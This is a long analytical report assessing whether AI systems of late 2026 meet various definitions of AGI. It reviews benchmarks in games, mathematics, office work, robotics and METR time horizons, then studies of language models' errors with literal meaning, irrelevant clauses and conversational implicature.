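With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now finds that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out the rules correctly. Astra's notes included a shorthand it had made up for the games, such as "retract10 to2" for moving a coloured mechanism to a certain length. In a separate trial with a third harness, Astra could also run code. It wrote a program to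 find routes through a maze with guards, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. The human players had no such tools, so that trial measured the model and its tools together.

These results count in Astra's favour on a criterion that Chollet published seven years earlier. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a job or a conversation. The foundation also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Walsh told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence.

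Results on a different set of puzzles give some reason to doubt that skill at one kind of puzzle carries over to another. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could see an analogy between coloured grids and something in the real world. In one puzzle, some cells stand for ice, which melts only where it touches hot water, and the total amount of water must stay the same. The 80 undergraduates in the study had one attempt per puzzle and gave an exactly correct answer 58% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best of four models, solved 48% of the puzzles with up to 12 attempts at each, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7%. All four models are much older than Astra, so the gap may since have closed.

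### Mathematics and open problems

GPT-6 Astra's strongest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems from undergraduate to research level, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

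High scores on published tests can be misleading. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had seen the earlier problems or their answers. The essay also warns against giving models exams designed for people, since bar examiners, for example, assume that no candidate has memorised thousands of books.

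Open problems are better evidence in this respect because they have no published solution to memorise. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, discusses an announcement that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in the autumn, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But people choose which open problems to give a model and usually publicise only the successes, so these results show what a model can do at its best but give little indication of how often it fails.

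The results also come from different systems. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI attributed its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped put the proof into a form a computer could check. Crediting one model with everything AI achieved in 2026 would therefore overstate that model's breadth.

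### Professional and physical work

Office tasks usually have no single correct answer, and models do less well at them. Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis built a test called MKA from 200 projects, with help from experts in 83 occupations. In one project, the model receives the floor plans, cross-sections and outside views of a five-storey building. It must find doors and windows that don't match and show the errors with extracts from the drawings. In another, it chooses roofs in Nottingham for solar panels, using maps, height data and sunlight records. Google estimates that each project would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours.

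Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met the most of the harder requirements, at 56.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 met 53%, but these differences are too small to establish a winner. The figures are weighted averages of requirements met, so the share of projects without any mistake could be much lower. They also don't show how many requirements a specialist would meet in the same time.

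In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present an even harder test of the same name, built around eleven lucrative fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They wanted it to leave room for progress at the frontier, so the best model's score of just 12% is partly a result of their choice of tasks, and it can't show that people would do better.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led its capabilities index. Epoch is one employer with unusual work, but this result is more direct evidence of whether a model could replace a person than a percentage with no human score for comparison.

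Average scores also don't show how consistently a model succeeds. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's figures for a test that requires finding and combining numbers from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The model answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts. It failed at least once on the rest, so someone who relied on a single answer could not know whether it was correct.

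Results are similar on tests of longer procedures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, the skill that Brockman stressed when he announced the AGI era. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Astra scored 41.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 completed a much larger project when one of its engineers asked it to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage and a login screen. A demonstration chosen by the company can't establish a success rate, but it does show that models can sometimes complete long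 projects.

OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026). When the company's president announced the AGI era, it was therefore unclear whether the model met the standard in the company's charter. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal second version of GDPval, but that gain doesn't show that the model outperforms people.

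The models are weakest at physical work. On 25 November Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including all those with a toy piano and an abacus. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main problem was grasping. Progress is fast, though. With partial credit, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, while the version released less than three months earlier scored 46.

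The software around the model may explain part of the weakness. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the firm Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls, and in all ten after Robocurve let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once. Low scores can therefore understate what a model could do with better tools.

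### The time horizon

The research organisation METR summarises ability in terms of how long tasks take people. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software and AI research, for which it has measured or estimated the time that a skilled person needs. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, because models succeed less often at longer tasks. In one form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

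Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only ten minutes for each.

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The last figure extrapolates well beyond the two published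 points, but it illustrates how much the horizon can shrink for work that tolerates few mistakes. Even 80% is low for work in stages. If a project has ten stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 11% of attempts.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of the update, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. No model met METR's standard on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.

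The latest values are less certain than the older ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report on the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities are getting harder to measure. Timing people on tasks that take weeks means paying each of them for weeks of skilled work, so some of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. If those estimates are double the true times, the horizon may also be about double its true value.

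Some critics think the curve overstates how well models do ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that testers prefer tasks a computer can mark, which leaves out much of the messiness of real projects. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the chart predicted. Company data also have a selection problem, since employees may hand over harder and vaguer work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the shortfall on judgment-heavy tasks in METR's own update supports Naam's main point.

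### Jaggedness

Mollick's word "jagged" fits a model that solves research mathematics but can't load a washing machine, a task people find easy. Astra's lead in mathematics and lag in software engineering would not be enough to make it jagged, because both fields are hard and people specialise too. The Yale Review essay adds that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks. Anyone who can solve a difficult equation can normally solve an easy one, but a model may fail at a problem very similar to one it has just solved.

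Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this at Google with 544 easy questions. In one, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the team asked 18 models each question several times.

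The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When one success in four attempts was enough, they scored 100%, so they had the ability that each question required. But when a family of question variants counted only if a model got every variant right on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. The worst of the 18 models scored 18.6% by that measure.

A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right for only about 61% of families. The best models did considerably better than that, which means that their failures were concentrated in certain families instead of being spread evenly. Most of their failures were in vision, and across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

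The test shows that the best models of November 2026 still failed at some things most people find easy, as Walsh had predicted of Astra. It can't show how common such failures are in everyday use, because the team chose questions for their "shock value" and kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Jaggedness also appears outside image tasks and robotics. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one commentator's impression of one model, and other users' experiences may differ, but critics who argue from mistakes about intention care most about this kind of failure.

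### The criteria one by one

The table applies the results to the main criteria for AGI. "Cannot decide" means that the tests don't settle the matter in either direction.

| Criterion | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient breadth and depth, compared with individual people (Chen, Belkin and colleagues) | Probably | The best models surpass most individuals in mathematics, coding, science and unfamiliar games. The criterion has no threshold, so nobody can prove that this is enough. |
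| At least equal to an unskilled human (Morris and colleagues, level 1) | Yes, for mental tasks | An unskilled adult could do little of the mathematical, technical and office work in these tests. |
| At least equal to the median skilled adult (Morris and colleagues, level 2) | Cannot decide | Few of the tests include results from skilled adults. Six models fell short of the employee standard that Hong used, but at one employer. |
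| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No, if physical work counts; otherwise cannot decide | Robots under the models' control can't do basic housework. Results on office work are mixed, and most lack a human comparison. |
| Matching a well-educated adult across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models would score higher, but their weights still normally stay fixed during use, and saved notes don't count. |
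| Passing a threshold in every family of tests, with sustained self-improvement (*The Geometry of Benchmarks*) | No | In November Altman denied that OpenAI's systems design their successors without human supervision. |
| Reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Cannot decide | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no threshold for AGI. |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize, following Chollet) | Cannot decide | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, but only in closed, predictable games and with OpenAI's harness. |

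Current systems do best on the two least demanding criteria, which compare them with individual people and with unskilled people. They do worse on criteria that require unsupervised work, lasting memory or physical skill. The claim that AGI has arrived is therefore much easier to defend under the criterion used by Chen and his co-authors than under the one in OpenAI's charter.

In a table published on 10 September, the AGI Society assessed GPT-6 Astra alone against tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, beginning with Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a human. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for that test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. It found that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the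 proposed abilities.

Running the missing tests would fill many of the gaps in the Society's table, but it would not help with a criterion that has no threshold. One proposal on the Society's list does have a threshold. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten very different tasks in advance and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

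## What mistakes do language models make about literal meaning?

Marcus has also tested language models on much simpler material. He and several linguists told them that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Anyone who knows English can answer from the sentence alone, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain a wrong answer.

### Who did what to whom

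In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) put 40 such questions to seven models between December 2023 and February 2024. To keep the language easy, they used common verbs, avoided negation, and gave everyone involved a proper name. The correct answer to half of the questions was yes, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word. For comparison, 400 native speakers of English each answered half of the questions three times. The paper reports 26,680 responses, but its figures of 24,000 from people and 1,680 from models add up to 25,680.

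As a group, the models did no better than chance, but their scores varied widely. GPT-4 answered 83% correctly, and Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, while Mixtral scored at chance and Bard below it. People got about 90% right, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

The team also measured stability, counting a model as stable on a question if all three of its answers agreed. Falcon was stable on 83% of questions and Bard, the least stable, on 66%. Random yes-or-no answers would all agree 25% of the time, so even Bard answered more consistently than chance. Google's Gemini was stable on 80%, but often because it repeated the same wrong answer.

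The study's main example is an answer from Gemini. The team told Gemini that Franck read to himself, and that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. When they asked whether Franck was read to, Gemini replied, "In this context, it's impossible to say for sure if Franck was read to." It added that more information would help, such as what John was reading. The correct answer is yes, because the statement lists Franck among John's listeners.

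*Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025), the Autonomous University of Barcelona's summary of the study, states that no human response contained errors of this type. That is true, but all 400 people replied with a single word, even when they were free to write more, so the team had no human reasons to compare with Gemini's. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) was better designed for that comparison because 100 adults wrote a short explanation with each answer.

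Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same questions to 120 new people. Half of them could see the statement and the question together, and they got 85% right. The others couldn't look back at the statement when answering, and they got 73% right. Falcon had scored 76% and GPT-4 81% when limited to one-word answers, both better than the people who couldn't reread.

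Goldberg and colleagues consider the lower human figure fairer, because people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. But an LLM has the whole statement available while it computes its answer, so it is more like the people who could look back. The models of 2023 still did somewhat worse than those people.

The choice of human figure no longer matters for newer models on these questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the paper in places calls o1-mini, answered all of them correctly. However, Goldberg and colleagues reused the published questions, so they can't rule out that o1 had seen some of them in training. New sentences with other names and verbs would be a stronger test.

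Some of the original errors may not have been errors about literal meaning. In 40% of the items, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, a reader may reasonably suppose that Alice kissed her back, but the only answer scored as correct was that nobody had kissed Mary. People, Bard and Gemini all did worse on these items. Goldberg's team also had two people re-mark the models' longer answers, and these markers judged the original scoring too harsh or wrong in 25% of cases.

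### What a single score hides

Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of a test correctly. Model A always gets the same questions right, while model B has a 70% chance on every question. If a tester asks each question three times, model A's answers will agree on every question. Model B's will agree on only about 37%, because 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. Developers could look for what model A's failures have in common, but a user of model B can't rely on any single answer.

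Repeating questions causes its own problems. A model's answers vary more at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable tokens and that the person running it can usually change. Goldberg and colleagues also suspect that Dentella's team repeated questions within one conversation. A model may then treat the repetition as a sign that its previous answer was wrong, as a person might.

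Another useful method is the minimal pair, two test items that differ in only one respect. "Mary deceived Lucy" and "Mary was deceived by Lucy" have the same names in the same order, but a different deceiver. A program that always named the first person as the deceiver would get one right and one wrong. Its 50% score would look like guessing, but comparing its two answers would reveal the rule it was following.

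Minimal pairs can also expose a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The Yale Review essay describes a neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. Rulers had often appeared in its training pictures of malignant lesions. Measuring its accuracy didn't reveal this problem, but testing it on two pictures of the same lesion, one with a ruler and one without, would have.

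The required answer format also affects the result. In Dentella's study, the models were more accurate when asked to answer in one word. Many wrote more anyway, and the team marked only the first relevant piece of information, ignoring contradictions after it. A one-word test can therefore miss bad reasoning such as Gemini's. It can also underestimate an ordinary LLM's ability, because the model can't write out the steps that would help it with a harder question.

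Researchers can test a model without asking it for an answer. Goldberg and colleagues took each statement and question, added either the right or the wrong answer, and measured the probability Llama 2 assigned to each version. The right answer was more probable for all 40 questions, although Llama 2's written replies had been correct only 66% of the time. The network had evidently learned more about these sentences than its replies showed. Users see only the replies, though, so the low score was still a good reason for caution about the product.

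Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, can raise or lower the model's score. One old puzzle asks where to bury the survivors of a plane crash on a border. The answer is that survivors are not buried. Dentella and colleagues give examples in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 missed this. A newer model may answer correctly only because it has memorized the solution. It may also repeat that solution when a tester changes "survivors" to "victims", and so fail a question it could otherwise have answered.

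### Judging whether a sentence is correct

An early complaint about ChatGPT was more about its explanations than its answers. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, asked it about sentences with agreement errors, such as "The key to the drawers are on the table". People sometimes miss these errors because a plural noun comes just before the verb. ChatGPT accepted a sentence that paired the plural subject "sounds" with "was", explaining that "was" is in the past tense and agrees with "sounds". No competent speaker would give that reason, because "were" is also in the past tense and is the form that "sounds" requires.

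ChatGPT also rejected a correct sentence about a child who ate breakfast with dirty socks. It treated the socks as part of the meal, when the child was wearing them.

Goldberg and colleagues later asked people to rate several of the sentences that linguists use in such tests, from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (fully grammatical). They gave GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, new sentences of the same types. In one version, they told GPT-4o to answer as a professional linguist.

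| Sentence that people rated | Verdict in Dentella and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as a linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | Grammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
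| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4o rejected the agreement error whichever instructions it was given. It correctly explained that the subject in its version of the sentence was "the price", so the verb should have been "is". The odd justification from 2023 didn't recur on this item. On average, people leaned towards accepting the faulty sentence.

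The sentence about dogs shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. It makes sense if "dog" is also read as a verb meaning "to follow", but most people don't see that. GPT-4o's rating rose from 2 to 7 when the instructions asked for a linguist's opinion. A tester who used only one set of instructions could have reported either that GPT-4o lacks the rule or that it has mastered it.

The sentences in the last two rows have nearly the same structure, but the one about the doctor is missing a verb. The one about the patient has a verb for each of its three nouns, since the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. People rated the faulty sentence low, but they rated the correct one even lower, so they were probably rejecting a confusing construction and hadn't noticed the missing verb. GPT-4o did no better. Under ordinary instructions it also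 rated the faulty sentence higher, and when told to answer as a linguist, it gave both a 7.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, found similar failures in a reasoning model. The group, which again includes Dentella and Marcus, tested o3-mini, a small version of OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort. The model accepted a sentence with a missing verb, and when asked to diagram such a sentence, it added a second "met". In a list of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five grammatical ones. One of those three was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which many ordinary speakers might also reject.

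The team also invented a word, "glart", that could be a noun or a verb. This made it harder for the model to rely on familiar phrases. o3-mini accepted strings of "glart" that had too many nouns for their verbs.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that o3 lacks basic principles of sentence structure. Their evidence is too thin to support this, because they used few sentences of each type, had no human participants, and often asked for expert analysis. A person can speak perfect English without being able to draw a syntactic tree. Other linguists judge the models' analysis more favourably. Gašper Beguš's team asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences, according to Pohl's account for the University of California. Beguš says the most advanced models are beginning to reflect on how language is organised.

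### Negation, quantifiers and pronouns

Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its words the same. A model that relied mainly on which words usually occur together would therefore tend to treat "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open" alike. Dentella and colleagues left negation out of their questions because earlier research had found that it lowers LLMs' performance.

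Murphy's study touches on negation with the sentence "Not three students arrived". o3-mini correctly called the sentence unacceptable, but explained only that it is odd and ungrammatical. Google's question about coffee mugs with no steam also involves negation, but answering it requires reading a picture as well. Neither test isolates a model's grasp of negation. A better test would pair many ordinary sentences with their negations and require the model to say what follows from each.

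Quantifiers are words such as "all", "some" and "more" that express how many things a statement applies to. Ben made a quantifier error when he concluded that nobody had paid Anna back. Murphy's team used a subtler kind, called an Escher sentence after the artist who drew impossible staircases. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" sounds fine, but "fewer athletes" has to be compared with another number, and "I have" doesn't supply one.

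o3-mini found nothing wrong with the sentence, so this failure persisted in a reasoning model of 2025. GPT-4o had accepted a similar one, as the table shows, and so did people on average. An Escher sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model understands less than a typical reader does.

In the same study, Murphy and colleagues asked o3-mini about six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table. "A circular table" usually means one table, though the six chairs could in principle be split between two tables, three around each. o3-mini chose the usual reading, as the question required. They criticise it for not explaining how the other reading could be true.

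o3-mini had no trouble with pronouns. The team asked it who "they" are in "Professors were mean but teachers were nice, they were likely moody", then asked again with the teachers mentioned first. The moody people are most naturally the professors in both versions, so a model that always chose the nearest noun would fail one of them. o3-mini gave reasonable answers to both. It also handled "Bill was happy but Mary was sad, he was probably overworked", in which the sad person seems more likely to be overworked but "he" refers to Bill. These few sentences show no remaining problem, but longer texts with more people would be much harder.

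### The irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned a well-known set of school arithmetic problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. They then made minimal pairs by adding a clause that has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

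The added clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. These models could do the arithmetic, as their scores on the original problems show, but they mistook a remark about size for an instruction to subtract.

BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did 17.5% worse on the altered problems. BGR's reporter also gave it the kiwi problem, and it answered correctly. That is consistent with Apple's result, because o1-preview still solved many of the altered problems. Trying a famous example once or twice is therefore a poor way to check whether a failure has been fixed.

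Apple did not release the problems with the added clauses, so later researchers have had to write their own. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote irrelevant clauses and, as a control, a second set with the same length and numbers but more neutral content. They included the control because an irrelevant clause makes a problem longer and may add a number, and either change might cause mistakes. They mainly tested Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and irrelevant clauses still caused errors.

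Irrelevant details also reduced the accuracy of some newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added two such details to each of 60 school problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 dropped by about 20%. That figure is imprecise because there were only 60 problems, and irrelevant details may affect the models more in Bangla than in English.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2025) measured how the problem grows. The researchers represented each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, which let them add a chosen number of distractions and check each step of the solution automatically. The error rate roughly followed a power law:

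error rate ≈ *c* × *m*^*b*

Here *m* is the number of distractions and *c* is a constant. The exponent *b* was larger for problems that needed more steps. If *b* is 0.5, doubling the distractions raises the error rate by about 41%, and if *b* is 1, the error rate doubles. The distractions caused mistakes in the arithmetic as well as in the choice of which quantities to use.

A more encouraging result comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which tested whether longer reasoning can make models perform worse. On arithmetic problems with simple irrelevant details, longer reasoning did not hurt the performance of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 or o4-mini, though a model could still make the mistake however long it reasoned.

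The failure therefore persisted in some 2025 models. None of these results comes from a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether the best systems of late 2026 still make errors like subtracting the small kiwis.

### Misreading the task

Researchers write most of these test items to provoke mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary requests. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts errors from about 7,000 wrong answers, given by 83 models on 35 existing tests, into 17 types. An LLM identified the first major error in each answer.

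Faulty logic was the most common type of error, followed by leaving out something the task required. Misunderstanding the task came fifth, ahead of factual errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to omissions and misreadings, although both are common. In their medical example, a patient's symptoms may usually suggest one diagnosis, but a detail of the case points to another.

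The ranking depends on the choice of tests and on the judgment of the LLM that sorted the errors. It also doesn't separate mistakes about literal meaning from mistakes about intention. A model that leaves out part of an answer may have misread the words of the request, or understood them and misjudged what the user needed.

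## What mistakes do language models make about what speakers intend?

To understand what a user needs, a model often has to go beyond the user's words. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people do this. He argued that people in a conversation normally assume that the others are cooperating, and he divided this cooperative principle into four rules, which he called maxims. Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2023), in *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?*, explain them roughly as follows:

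- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't assert what you know to be false.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear and avoid ambiguity.

Implicatures often arise when a remark seems to break one of these maxims. *Does the right temporo-parietal junction play a role in processing indirect speech*, a brain-stimulation study, gives the example of someone who asks, "Did you bring your cat to the vet?" and is told that the cat got hurt jumping off a table. The reply doesn't mention the vet, but the listener assumes it is relevant, knows that people take injured cats to the vet, and concludes that the answer is yes. In an example from Bojić and colleagues, two men are standing at a bus stop in pouring rain and one calls the weather marvellous. His remark is so obviously false that the other man takes it as a joke.

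### Two sentences with "if"

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models interpret a speaker's conditionals. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" and "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" both have the form "if *p*, then *q*", but the first suggests that there will be no money unless the listener mows the lawn, while the second suggests that there is pizza whether or not the listener is hungry.

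The table shows when "if *p*, then *q*" is true in classical logic and on each of these two readings.

| *p* | *q* | Classical logic | Strengthened reading (*q* only if *p*, as with the lawn) | Independent reading (*q* in any case, as with the pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | True | False |

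In classical logic, the conditional is false only if *p* is true and *q* is false. So if nobody mows the lawn, the speaker can still give the listener $50, for example for cooking dinner, without having said anything false. Listeners usually rule this out because they expect a cooperative speaker to mention other ways of earning the money. In the pizza example, they know that being hungry doesn't affect whether there is a pizza in the oven, so they take "if you're hungry" as a remark about when the information would be useful.

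Suppose *p* is false and someone asks whether *q* is true. Classical logic gives the answer "I can't tell", because the conditional is true in both the last two rows. The strengthened reading gives "no", and the independent reading gives "yes".

### What people and models answered

Morosi and colleagues used this difference to find out which reading people and models had chosen. In one item, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows it. The question is "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?", and the answer scored as correct is no. In another, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza, and the correct answer is yes. The control items required no implicature, because *p* was true and the text stated whether *q* was true.

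The team recruited 364 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish and kept the answers of 313. In October and November 2025, it gave the same items, in all four languages, to 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some much smaller and older systems.

People gave the strengthened reading of sentences like the one about the lawn in over 88% of cases, and the independent reading of sentences like the one about pizza in about 57%. An earlier study of English speakers found similar rates, 82% and 58%. The models did as well as people on the control items but far worse on the others, where a model's odds of giving the expected answer were about 33 times lower than a person's. Results were similar in all four languages.

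Most of the models followed one of two rigid strategies:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, kept to classical logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn-type questions and 3% of the pizza-type ones.
- Eight models, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, used the strengthened reading for both types. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn-type questions but only 17% of the pizza-type ones.

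Of the other five, three were inconsistent, one tended to answer yes to everything, and DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, got nothing right. Morosi and colleagues conclude that LLMs are good at literal meaning but poor at adjusting it to context. They attribute this weakness to the models' lack of contact with the real world.

The team also tested whether three features of a model's design predicted its accuracy over all the items, and found no statistically significant differences. Models with openly available weights averaged 63% and closed ones 67%. Models that use the whole network for every token averaged 64%, and those that use only selected parts averaged 66%. Reasoning models averaged 65% and ordinary ones 64%.

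These results don't rule out a modest effect of design, because 25 models are too few to reveal one. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Companies often keep the architecture of closed models secret, and the study lists GPT-4o-mini as a reasoning model, although OpenAI didn't train it as one.

### Were the models wrong?

The lawn question alone doesn't clearly show that GPT-5 made a mistake. Mary's words don't entail that Paul got nothing, and the question was what is true "based on what Mary says", so a careful lawyer might answer that her statement leaves the matter open. The study counted this answer as a failure because most people infer that he got nothing. Failing to answer as people do may matter in conversation, but it isn't a logical error.

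The models' actual answers are also unclear. The team sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but sorted the models' answers only into true and false. A model that follows classical logic should answer that it can't tell, which fits neither category. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores make sense if it usually gave such an answer and the team counted it as wrong. If it had answered yes or no each time, its scores would mean that in most cases it answered that Paul was paid for a lawn he hadn't mowed, and that there was no pizza.

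The answer "no" is ambiguous too. Someone who says no to the question about Paul may mean that he didn't get the money, or only that Mary's words don't establish that he did. A person or model who took the question to be about what Mary's words establish would also say no to the pizza question. The study attributes this pattern to a fixed strengthened reading, but some of the eight models may have been cautious instead.

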